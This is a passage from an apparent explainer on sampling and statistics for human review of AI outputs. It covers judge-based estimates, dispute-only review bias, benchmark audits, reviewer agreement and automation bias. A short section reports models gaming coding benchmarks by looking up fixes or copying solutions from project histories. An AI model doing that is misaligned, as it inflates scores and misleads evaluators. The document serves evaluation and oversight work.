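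This subtracts too much and goes past the true rate of 6.64%, because the formula treats each surplus flagged output as one surplus bad output. In this sample, replacing an unflagged output with a flagged one adds only about 0.58 of a bad output on average (60% minus 2%). Later versions of the method estimate how much to scale the correction. If the company multiplies the two-point surplus of flagged outputs by 0.58, it subtracts 1.16 points from 7.75% and gets 6.59%. Weighting the two strata by size gives the same answer.

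This overlap explains why a team that already stratifies by score gains little from a correction. Liu and colleagues calculated that, with ten score bands, the best possible correction of this kind would cut mean squared error by only 1% to 5.3%. Corrections helped much more when there were no score bands.

A poor judge makes this method's interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate, because the checked outputs also show the judge's errors. The correction for the shop's refund assistant, by contrast, becomes unstable when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version of the method for yes-or-no verdicts, which needs no estimate of the judge's flagging rates.

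The basic method requires a plan and a random sample from the population in question. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation assume that earlier verdicts don't influence which items people judge next.

### How many human ratings a review needs

Kim starts with the number of human ratings that a study would need without a judge, then calculates how far a judge can reduce it. The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. An R² of 0 means that the judge is no help, and an R² of 1 means that it predicts the human ratings perfectly. If every output has the same chance of a human check, Kim's formula amounts to

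N ÷ n* = 1 + ((1 − π) ÷ π) × (1 − R²)

Here N is the number of outputs the judge rates, n* is the number of human ratings needed without a judge, and π is the share of outputs that people check.

Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and R² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human ratings give the same precision. If it rates only 400, the study needs about 92. Each additional judge rating helps less than the one before, and the number of human ratings can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without the judge. Here that minimum is 60. A weak judge helps little, however many outputs it rates. If n* is 100, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92 when R² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 when R² is 0.8.

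Agreement is a poor substitute for R² in these calculations. The judge in the 10,000-output example wrongly flags 320 good outputs and misses 184 bad ones, so it agrees with people about 95% of the time. But its R² is only about 0.40, because a judge that flagged nothing would still agree with them 93% of the time. By Kim's formula, 400 random checks with this judge are about as informative as 650 without it. The judge is therefore useful for reducing the number of human checks, but this result doesn't support dropping them.

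Kim recommends collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them less well. In one example, the judge rates 500 outputs of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. Matching 200 human ratings then takes at least 94, with 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. A design that uses 150 and 45 also reaches the target, but it needs 195 ratings, more than twice as many.

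Most of that difference comes from avoiding a bad split. By the same formula, checking both kinds at one rate would take about 101 ratings, only seven more than the best design. Across the cases Kim compared, adjusting the rates saved at most 12.9%, and barely 2% when R² was 0.6 for one kind and 0.3 for the other. A team that doesn't know where its judge is weak therefore loses little by using a single rate.

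The main risk is a wrong estimate of R², which has to come from a pilot. If the team plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, the 65 ratings in the earlier example are equivalent to only about 106 ratings instead of 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low figure or trying a range. The framework also assumes that human ratings are correct and that each output has one rater, so it is less useful for ambiguous outputs.

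### Which failures are worth a reviewer's time

When a team wants to find failures before users see them, the riskiest outputs aren't necessarily the best ones to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that reviewers should also consider whether they can fix an error once they have found it. They rank outputs by

review value = risk of being wrong × ease of correction × impact ÷ cost of review

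A reviewer with limited time might do more good by checking a moderately suspicious number than a highly suspicious claim about a study's scope. A wrong number is easy to correct from the table it came from, whereas correcting an overstated scope may require the reviewer to reconstruct what the evidence supports.

Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers based on two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and one of scientific claims. Half the answers were correct, and the researchers had inserted an error into each of the others. They scored each of the five kinds of error for ease of correction, from 1.00 for a wrong number to 0.09 for a distorted scope, and for impact, from 1 to 3. The simulated review could cover 20% of the answers, or 144.

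Ranking by risk and ranking by review value caught almost the same number of wrong answers, about 142 and 144. But only about 43 of those caught by the risk ranking were repairable under the benchmark's rules, compared with about 102 for the review-value ranking. As a result, 88.1% of all wrong answers remained uncorrected with the risk ranking and 71.6% with the review-value ranking. The review-value ranking also did better with review budgets of 5%, 10% and 40%, and when wrong answers made up between 5% and 30% of the total instead of half.

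The ranking by review value gained this advantage by giving low priority to errors that are hard to fix. It selected nearly all the wrong numbers for review and none of the distorted scopes. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by impact, it left 66.8% of the weighted total unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the risk ranking. Its advantage also depends on counting only corrections as successes. If reviewers can withhold a bad answer instead of correcting it, the two rankings are almost equally good, and a team that worries most about serious errors may prefer the risk ranking.

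The result depends heavily on synthetic assumptions. Park and colleagues chose the scores for ease and impact by hand, and assumed that every review costs the same. They also used the type of error to decide whether it was repairable, so no error of distorted scope counted as repairable, though a human reviewer might well fix one. The ranking's advantage therefore comes partly from assumptions that the researchers built into the test. When they raised the two components of the ease score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared, with 88.8% of wrong answers uncorrected against 88.1%. Smaller random changes mostly left it intact. The experiment supports asking whether a reviewer can act on an error, but a team would need records from its own reviewers to quantify the answer.

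A smaller test compared ways of choosing 40 of 200 answers for review. Ranking the answers by self-confidence turned up 24 wrong ones, compared with about 20 for random selection and 36 for an automated checker that scored risk.

### Splitting a budget between finding and measuring

The US Internal Revenue Service has to find unpaid tax and measure it every year. It audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and runs separate targeted audits to collect the money. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used audit data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could do both. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000.

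Auditing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million, compared with $12.7 million from choosing returns at random. But the targeted audits misestimated average underpayment by 16.4%, because a model had to estimate the underpayment on returns that nobody audited. Drawing even 10% of the audits at random cut this error by more than a factor of 2.5. A mixed design with known selection probabilities recovered $40.5 million and was off by only 0.6% on average, though its individual estimates varied more than those from fully random audits (a standard deviation of 24.5% against 14.7%). Underpaid tax comes in very unequal amounts, so a review with yes-or-no verdicts may face a different trade-off.

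A team that has to do both tasks can set the size of the random sample first, then use its remaining review capacity for the search.

1. Choose the highest failure rate among unflagged outputs that the team could accept without knowing about it, and divide 3 by that rate. The result is the number of unflagged outputs to check at random. A limit of 1.5% requires 200 checks, and a limit of 0.5% requires 600.
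2. Put the outputs that most need attention, because of their risk, impact or ease of correction, in a stratum of their own and check all of them.
3. Check a random sample of the remaining flagged outputs.

With 400 checks, the company might spend 200 on unflagged outputs, 100 on the flagged outputs with the worst scores, and 100 on a random sample of the other 700. Suppose people find 4, 85 and 56 bad outputs respectively. The 85 count once each, because people checked that whole stratum, and the other two results get the usual weights:

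(9,200 × 4 ÷ 200) + 85 + (700 × 56 ÷ 100) = 184 + 85 + 392 = 661

The estimate is 6.6%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. The reviewers found 145 bad outputs, compared with 124 with the equal split, and the margin hardly changed.

The company should move checks away from the random part only if nobody will use the results to estimate how often the assistant fails. Even then, it should keep some random checks, because they are its only way to discover failures that the judge misses. If they reveal a new kind of failure, reviewers can look for more examples but should leave those out of the estimate.

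## What happens when only disputed outputs are checked

Many reviews include no random sample. People check an answer only when a program failed it, two judges disagreed about it, or somebody complained. Even if every correction is right, the total can end up less accurate than it was before the review.

Suppose an automated grader passes 700 of a model's 1,000 answers and fails 300, and is wrong about 10% of each group.

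| | Actually correct | Actually wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passed | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Grader failed | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

A grader passes 700 of a model's 1,000 answers, giving it a score of 70%. But the grader has wrongly passed 70 answers and wrongly failed 30, so the model's true accuracy is 66%. The model's developer disputes the 300 failures, and reviewers check them all without making any mistakes, find the 30 correct answers and raise the score to 73%. This cuts the number of wrong verdicts from 100 to 70, but the score is now 7 points too high instead of 4, because the 30 wrong failures had offset 30 of the 70 wrong passes.

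Let a be the share of all answers that the grader wrongly passes, and b the share that it wrongly fails. If the reviewers judge correctly, then

score before review = true score + a − b

score after reviewing only the failures = true score + a

Reviewing only the failures brings the score closer to the truth only when wrongly failed outputs are more than twice as common as wrongly passed ones. Here 3% of outputs were wrongly failed and 7% were wrongly passed, so reviewing only the failures makes the score less accurate. Reviewing only the passes lowers the score to 63%.

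Stratified sampling corrects the estimate. If reviewers divide the same 300 checks between 210 random passes and 90 random failures, they should find 189 correct answers among the passes and 9 among the failures, for a total of 198 in 300, or 66%. The margin of error is about 2.8 points, which rules out both 70% and 73%. Reviewers who have already checked all the failures only need to add a random sample of passes. If they find 10 wrong answers in 100 passes, they can infer that about 70 of the full 700 are wrong and lower the estimate from 73% to 66%, give or take 3.8 points.

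### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers worked out the theory of selective checking decades ago, because doctors rarely give everyone the definitive test for a disease. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of prostate cancer. Men have a blood test for a protein called PSA, and doctors recommend a biopsy only if the level exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Researchers therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

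Suppose 1,000 men have the blood test and 100 of them have cancer. The test flags 150 men, including 60 of the 100 with cancer, so its *sensitivity* (the share of men with cancer whom it flags) is 60%. It clears 810 of the 900 men without cancer, so its *specificity* is 90%. Doctors biopsy all 150 flagged men but only 85 of the other 850, and find four cancers among those 85. A researcher who counts only the men who had biopsies will calculate a sensitivity of 94% (60 of the 64 with cancer) and a specificity of 47% (81 of the 171 without). *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the same rule, that studies which verify only positive results overestimate sensitivity and underestimate specificity. A company that sends human reviewers mostly the outputs its automated judge has flagged will likewise conclude that the judge catches nearly every bad output.

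Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that this correction uses the proportions among people who had the definitive test to estimate how many of the others have the disease. Four cancers in 85 unflagged men imply 40 in 850, which gives the true sensitivity of 60 in 100.

This correction becomes unreliable when the test misses few cases, as the title of the prostate paper warns. By chance, the 85 biopsies might have found two cancers, which would have implied a sensitivity of 75%, or seven, which would have implied 46%.

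It also goes wrong if doctors had some other reason for choosing those 85 men. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease. People who pass it generally have the definitive test only if something else suggests that they are ill. Applying the disease rate in this smaller group to everyone who passed would overstate how many cases the stress test misses. The same thing happens if reviewers open an unflagged output only when it looks odd. Researchers have often overlooked this problem, which is called verification bias. One review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals, and another found it in 31 of 33 studies of coronary artery disease.

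A study can also check both groups but one less carefully than the other. In a large study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray test. For the other 74, researchers relied on the absence of later signs of a clot. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. An AI review has the same weakness if several experts study each flagged output while one person skims the rest.

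### Discrepant analysis

*Discrepant analysis* is a way of judging a new test against an older, imperfect one. Researchers run both tests on every sample, use a third test on the samples where the two disagree, and recalculate the new test's performance using the results. In the 1990s the statistician Alula Hadgu and others objected that this favours the new test, because researchers don't recheck samples where both tests made the same mistake.

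Suppose a company compares an automated judge with human labels on 1,000 answers. The two agree on 900, so the judge's apparent accuracy is 90%. An adjudicator then rules on the 100 disagreements and sides with the judge in 40, and the company reports 94%. The figure could not have gone down, since the adjudicator only saw cases that already counted against the judge. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would have raised it to about 95%. If the judge and the human labels are both wrong on 45 of the 900 answers they agree on, the judge's true accuracy is 855 + 40 in 1,000, or 89.5%, which is much closer to the original 90% than to the reported 94%.

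Laboratories still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further tests on 62 results that differed from those of the comparison method. In one case, the comparison method had found *E. coli* and the new panel had not. A further test was also negative, so the researchers changed the panel's result from "false negative" to "true negative". After such changes, the panel's agreement with positive results rose to 95.3%, although 34 of the 62 discrepancies remained unresolved.

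A majority vote among three tests doesn't remove the problem if the third test is run only when the first two disagree. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers ran a third test on samples where two tests for respiratory viruses disagreed, and accepted whichever result two of the three supported. When the first two tests agreed, their result was accepted without a third test, even though both could have been wrong. *Investigation of the performance of serological assays used for Lyme disease testing* also judged tests by their consensus. The researchers acknowledged that this might have made some tests look better or worse than they were, but thought it justifiable because they had no definitive test.

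*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes a safer approach, reporting what an investigation of the discrepancies found but leaving the original performance figures unchanged. A company checking an automated judge can do the same. It can also have the adjudicator review a random sample of the answers where the judge and the human labels agree, mixed in with the disagreements. If the adjudicator finds 5 shared mistakes in 100 of those answers, the company can estimate 45 in all 900 and correct its 94% figure to 89.5%.

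### Two audits of coding benchmarks

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't. In another 26, the tests covered features that the description never mentioned. For example, one task came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description mentioned only one, but its tests covered all three, so models often fixed the bug described and still failed.

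The 59.4% figure applies to problems that OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. For the whole benchmark, the audit gives only a minimum of 82 in 500, or 16.4%, because it did not examine the other 362 problems. Even that minimum matters, because a model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

Starting with failures works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but poorly for finding tests that accept bad work, because models pass those easily. It also misses faulty problems that a model solves for the wrong reason. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the software's release notes about an option that the tests required and the description did not. If o3 had memorized similar details, it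 may have consistently solved some faulty problems, which would have kept them out of the audit.

OpenAI therefore had good grounds to stop reporting scores on the benchmark, but not to calculate corrected scores. Giving models credit for their failures on the 82 faulty problems would have raised every score without removing any undeserved passes.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro used the automated filter described earlier, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The filter processed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, so it could also find tests that were too lenient. The engineers identified lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Lenient tests seem harder for AI agents to detect, so the 445 tasks the filter passed may contain more of them.

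The audit can't show how many of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag were broken. If 5% were, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 271, or from 34% of the benchmark to 37%. Checking a random 100 of the 445 would have put a useful upper limit on the number missed. If none of the 100 had been broken, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that the filter had missed no more than about 13 broken tasks.

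Mixing in random unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would also have helped OpenAI test the reviewers by comparing their labels for the two groups. None of the 286 flagged tasks had "not broken" as its most common human label. The filter may have been very accurate, or engineers who knew the tasks were suspect may have tended to find something wrong.

The benchmark's best scores suggest a problem with passes too. Models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. But if 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes may have been good work that happened to match an overly strict test, and others may have come from copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after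 finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Hyrax (2026), a company blog, gives a second-hand account of an audit that examined only successful runs. Researchers at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reportedly found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs, the model had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Counting all those runs as failures would have cut the model's score from 87.1% to about 32%. Instead, Cursor reran the test with the project histories sealed and internet access restricted, and the model scored 73.0%, so it could apparently solve most of the tasks without looking up the answer. Reviewers could tell from a transcript that the model had looked up a fix, but they needed the second run to measure how much it had depended on doing so.

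### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

In 2026, Epoch AI audited its whole FrontierMath benchmark rather than only the problems that models failed. In May, it said it believed most of the fatal errors flagged by its AI-assisted review were real. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. This means 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were faulty. The first flags covered only about a third of the benchmark, so the final count must include around 30 problems that were not flagged at first.

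Because the audit covered all of FrontierMath, 42% is a much better estimate of its overall fault rate than 59.4% is of SWE-bench Verified's. The estimate still depends on Epoch AI's review having found the errors, and it doesn't show how often the faults changed a model's score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores were higher on the corrected version and that the ranking of models was similar. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

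Looking only at failures does less harm on a test like this one. To pass wrongly, a model usually has to give the same wrong answer as the answer key, which is unlikely when the answer is a long number or a formula. Wrongful failures are therefore probably far more common than wrongful passes, and correcting them should make scores more accurate. Earlier corrections fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes faults in two problems found during a test of GPT-5.2 Pro, and every correction it reports gave a model more credit. Some problem writers also looked at successful solutions. One of them, Jay Pantone, found the solutions to his two problems valid but noted that they relied on numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

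For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, the selection took place while the benchmark was being built. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) tested each proposed question on leading AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. This removes easy questions but keeps those with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong.

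Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and leaves 190, but all 50 faulty ones stay in, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

Human reviewers then had to catch the faulty questions. Phan and colleagues used graduate-level reviewers first, then had organisers and experts approve the questions. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors, which is another form of dispute-only review.

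*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used an AI agent and independent experts to check the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse checked every question of this type, so the result isn't inflated by selecting questions that looked wrong. However, these questions make up only 13% of the benchmark, so the result can't be applied to all of it. If the 2,179 questions that FutureHouse did not examine were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be about 4%.

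Even for chemistry and biology, the figure depends on the standard used to judge answers, since a published paper that contradicts an answer may itself be wrong. Scale AI, which created the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, later ran its own checks and got 18%, or 25% under a different rule for counting expert disagreement.

### Appeals against content moderation

When a platform's software removes a post, the person who wrote it can usually appeal to the platform. In the EU, users can also take some disputes to independent out-of-court bodies, and Meta's Oversight Board rules on a small selection of cases from Meta's platforms. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewers reverse. It depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform is wrong, though people often read it as the platform's error rate.

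Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in a month, 5,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 400 of the wrongful removals and 600 of the correct ones. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they will overturn 40% of the decisions they see, eight times the 5% error rate across all removals.

The overturn rate can also be too low. If spammers use a program to file another 39,000 hopeless appeals, the rate falls to 1%, even though the platform has removed the same posts. A platform can raise its overturn rate by making appeals more tedious, if that mainly discourages people with weak cases.

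Each further stage of appeal again changes the share of wrong decisions among the cases reviewed. Suppose the platform's own reviewers catch only 300 of the 400 wrong removals. Of the 700 people who lose, 100 appeal to an outside body, which correctly overturns half of those decisions. In the same month, the platform has an error rate of 5% and overturn rates of 30% at the first stage and 50% at the second.

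A dispute body's procedures can affect its figures too. If it rules for the user whenever the platform fails to send the disputed post, its overturn rate partly measures how often platforms respond. The Oversight Board looks for difficult and significant cases, so it might overturn many decisions made by even a careful moderator.

Overturned appeals do provide a minimum error rate. If the platform's reviewers and the outside body together overturn 350 of the 100,000 removals, and their rulings are correct, at least 0.35% of the removals were wrong. Learning the actual error rate requires reviewing a random sample of all removals, including those that nobody appealed. Learning how often the platform wrongly leaves posts up requires a separate sample of posts that are still up.

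### Why review disputes anyway

Reviewing only disputed outputs can be worthwhile even if it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. In the moderation example, a perfect reviewer who reads the 1,000 original appeals corrects 400 wrong removals, while one who reads 1,000 random removals corrects about 50. Someone who has lost an account or an income also needs a decision on their own case, which an accurate estimate of the platform's error rate wouldn't provide.

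People who dispute a verdict often bring evidence. A programmer whose fix fails a test can point to the line that rejects it, and one confirmed error is enough to show that the test needs repair.

However, only those who complain benefit, and mistakes in their favour remain. This is especially unfair when models are being compared. Suppose the grader at the start of this section gives two developers' models 70% each, with the same errors. If only one developer has the staff to contest all 300 of its model's failures, that model rises to 73% while the other stays at 70%, although both have a true accuracy of 66%.

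Regrading every model whenever a dispute exposes a fault prevents part of this problem. Epoch AI did this after finding the two faulty problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, and also gave extra credit to three versions of GPT-5.2 and to GPT-5 Pro. All the scores may still be too high after regrading, but no model gains an advantage merely because its developer complained.

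## How far reviewers' verdicts can be relied on

Most of the worked examples so far assumed that reviewers judge correctly, but reviewers misread rules, miss things in long transcripts and rely on answers a machine has already given them. Organising reviews carefully can prevent some of these errors and make it possible to measure many of the rest.

### Organising the judging

In double review, two people judge each output separately and a third decides the cases where they disagree. Suppose each of the three is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. A single reviewer would get 10 of 100 outputs wrong. Two reviewers would both be wrong on about one output and would disagree on 18. The third would get about two of those 18 wrong, leaving about three wrong verdicts in total. The review would need 218 verdicts instead of 100.

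The gain depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. If both have misread the same rule, or have seen the same wrong suggestion from a machine, they will agree on the same mistakes, and the third person will never see them.

Reviewers should work without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated judge's. They also shouldn't know which model produced an output, because a name can affect their judgment. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) recounts experiments in which evaluators read identical texts labelled as human or AI writing and preferred those labelled human, even when the label was false. Removing the name may not be enough if a transcript contains other clues. A simple check is to ask reviewers at the end to guess the model, since the blinding has failed if they guess much better than chance.

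A review that uses both people and an automated judge can proceed in this order:

1. Two people judge each output and record their verdicts and reasons.
2. The automated judge gives its own verdict without access to theirs.
3. The team compares the verdicts and notes the cause of each difference, such as a missed line in the transcript or a vague rule. Reviewers may change their minds, but their first verdicts stay on record.
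4. A third person decides the remaining differences without knowing which verdict came from the machine. This person also judges a random sample of outputs on which everyone agreed.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling what texts reveal about their writers, used much the same order. Annotators saw the model's answers only after giving their own, which kept their first judgments independent, and an expert later reviewed the disagreements. The model's answers were still useful because they included some examples that people had missed in batches of more than 10,000, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which belonged under "vegetarian".

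Kraus and Kroll recommend that reviewers do practice rounds before they start, with someone available to answer questions, and that they work in short batches to limit mistakes from fatigue.

### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose they judge 100 outputs as follows.

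| | B: violation | B: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no violation | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 outputs. But each of them calls 30% of the outputs violations, so if they handed out those verdicts at random they would both say "violation" on 9% of outputs (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "no violation" on 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and

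kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These reviewers' agreement was about halfway between the two.

When violations are rare, kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, can be low even though reviewers usually agree. If two reviewers both flag 2 of 100 outputs, both clear 90, and disagree on the other 8, with each flagging 4 of them, they agree 92% of the time, but kappa is only 0.29. Kappa can be higher with less agreement when passes and failures are about equally common. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an automated judge matched the majority verdict of human experts in only 83.3% of cases, but kappa was 0.667 because the agreement expected by chance was 50%, compared with 89% in the first example.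 A review should report the whole table of verdicts as well as kappa, so that readers can see how common violations were.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two reviewers. Kraus and Kroll recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone judges every output, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people judge different outputs.

A low kappa is often a sign that the rules need work. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged how risky 125 actions by AI agents were and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had three people label 120 software tools that agents can use. Kappa was 0.89 on whether a tool handled sensitive data and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. The two studies used different people and material, so they are only loosely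 comparable, but the difference fits the earlier advice that reviewers apply a description more consistently than a general standard like "risky".

Kappa doesn't show whether reviewers disagree because a rule is vague or because one of them is stricter. In the table, each reviewer flagged 10 outputs that the other cleared. If A had flagged 19 that B cleared, and B only one that A cleared, kappa would hardly change (0.54), but the likely explanation would be that A was applying a lower threshold than B, which a few borderline examples might fix. Calculating kappa separately for each rule also helps, because a single bad rule can produce most of the disagreement.

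Reviewers can disagree too much for their scores to support a comparison. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts scored analyses by AI agents with and without extra "skills". On average, the gap between two experts' scores for the same output was larger than the gap between the two kinds of agent. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including that the raters had too little training and that the outputs were all about equally good. It recommends calibration examples and separate scores for factual correctness and method.

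### Measuring mistakes with known cases

High agreement doesn't mean that the verdicts are right. If two reviewers are each wrong on 10% of outputs and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of outputs, and only about 1% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on everything and have a perfect kappa, but 10% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong.

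A team can measure reviewers' accuracy by including outputs whose correct verdicts it already knows. It might take these from an earlier investigation that settled them beyond reasonable doubt, or make them by inserting errors into good outputs. Reviewers can be told that the review includes known cases, but not which ones. The known cases need to include good outputs as well as bad ones, since a reviewer who flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The team leaves the known cases out of the review's results.

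Testing a reviewer on 20 known violations gives only a rough estimate of their catch rate. If the reviewer catches 15, the estimate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. That is still precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses most violations.

*EduPanel* (2026) applied this test to experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If reviewers with these rates objected to 20% of the outputs in a real review, the correction used earlier for the shop's automated judge would give a true error rate of (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.44 − 0.10), or about 29%.

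Planting known mistakes can also show how many real ones an AI checker has missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. People examined 316 possible mistakes that it flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contained about 438, and people who checked only the flagged ones missed about 175. But the checker's catch rate varied from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical mistakes, so the estimate depends on how closely the planted mistakes resemble the real ones.

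### When reviewers see the machine's verdict

An older experiment shows how large automation bias can be. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

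The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. A review form will therefore lead reviewers to agree with the machine if accepting its verdict takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation.

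When an output is ambiguous, a suggestion can change people's labels without making anyone clearly wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task. Two reviewers who see the same suggestion may then agree more often, which raises kappa and hides the ambiguity the review was meant to find.

Experts are more easily swayed by a model outside their own field. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reconsidered cases where they and a model had disagreed about what was relevant in an AI-written report. They adopted the model's answer more often when the topic was close to their specialty than when it was within it. The experiment covered just ten questions in each setting, and deferring isn't always a mistake, since a model's explanation can supply a detail that the expert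 lacked. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical research, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. A review of specialised material therefore needs adjudicators from the specific field, or at least ones who see the evidence before the model's answer.

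*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. In all four that found none, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Five of the nine that found it had recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments came from participants who had no reason to check carefully. That can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, though they too were in an experiment and no patient depended on their answers.

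*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with members of the general public. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Switching to a wrong recommendation counted as automation bias, which occurred at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Having participants commit to an answer first may have reduced this bias, but the study didn't test that.

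There is also some encouraging evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received an AI assessment of the patient before the consultation. In an analysis, their clinical notes were barely distinguishable from those of the other doctors, so there was no sign that they had copied the AI's conclusions. The result doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

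A system can also withhold its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the cases that clinicians wrongly cleared.

### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents often need a person's approval before they send a message, delete a file or spend money. The reviewer judges one action at a time and usually sees only what the system displays.

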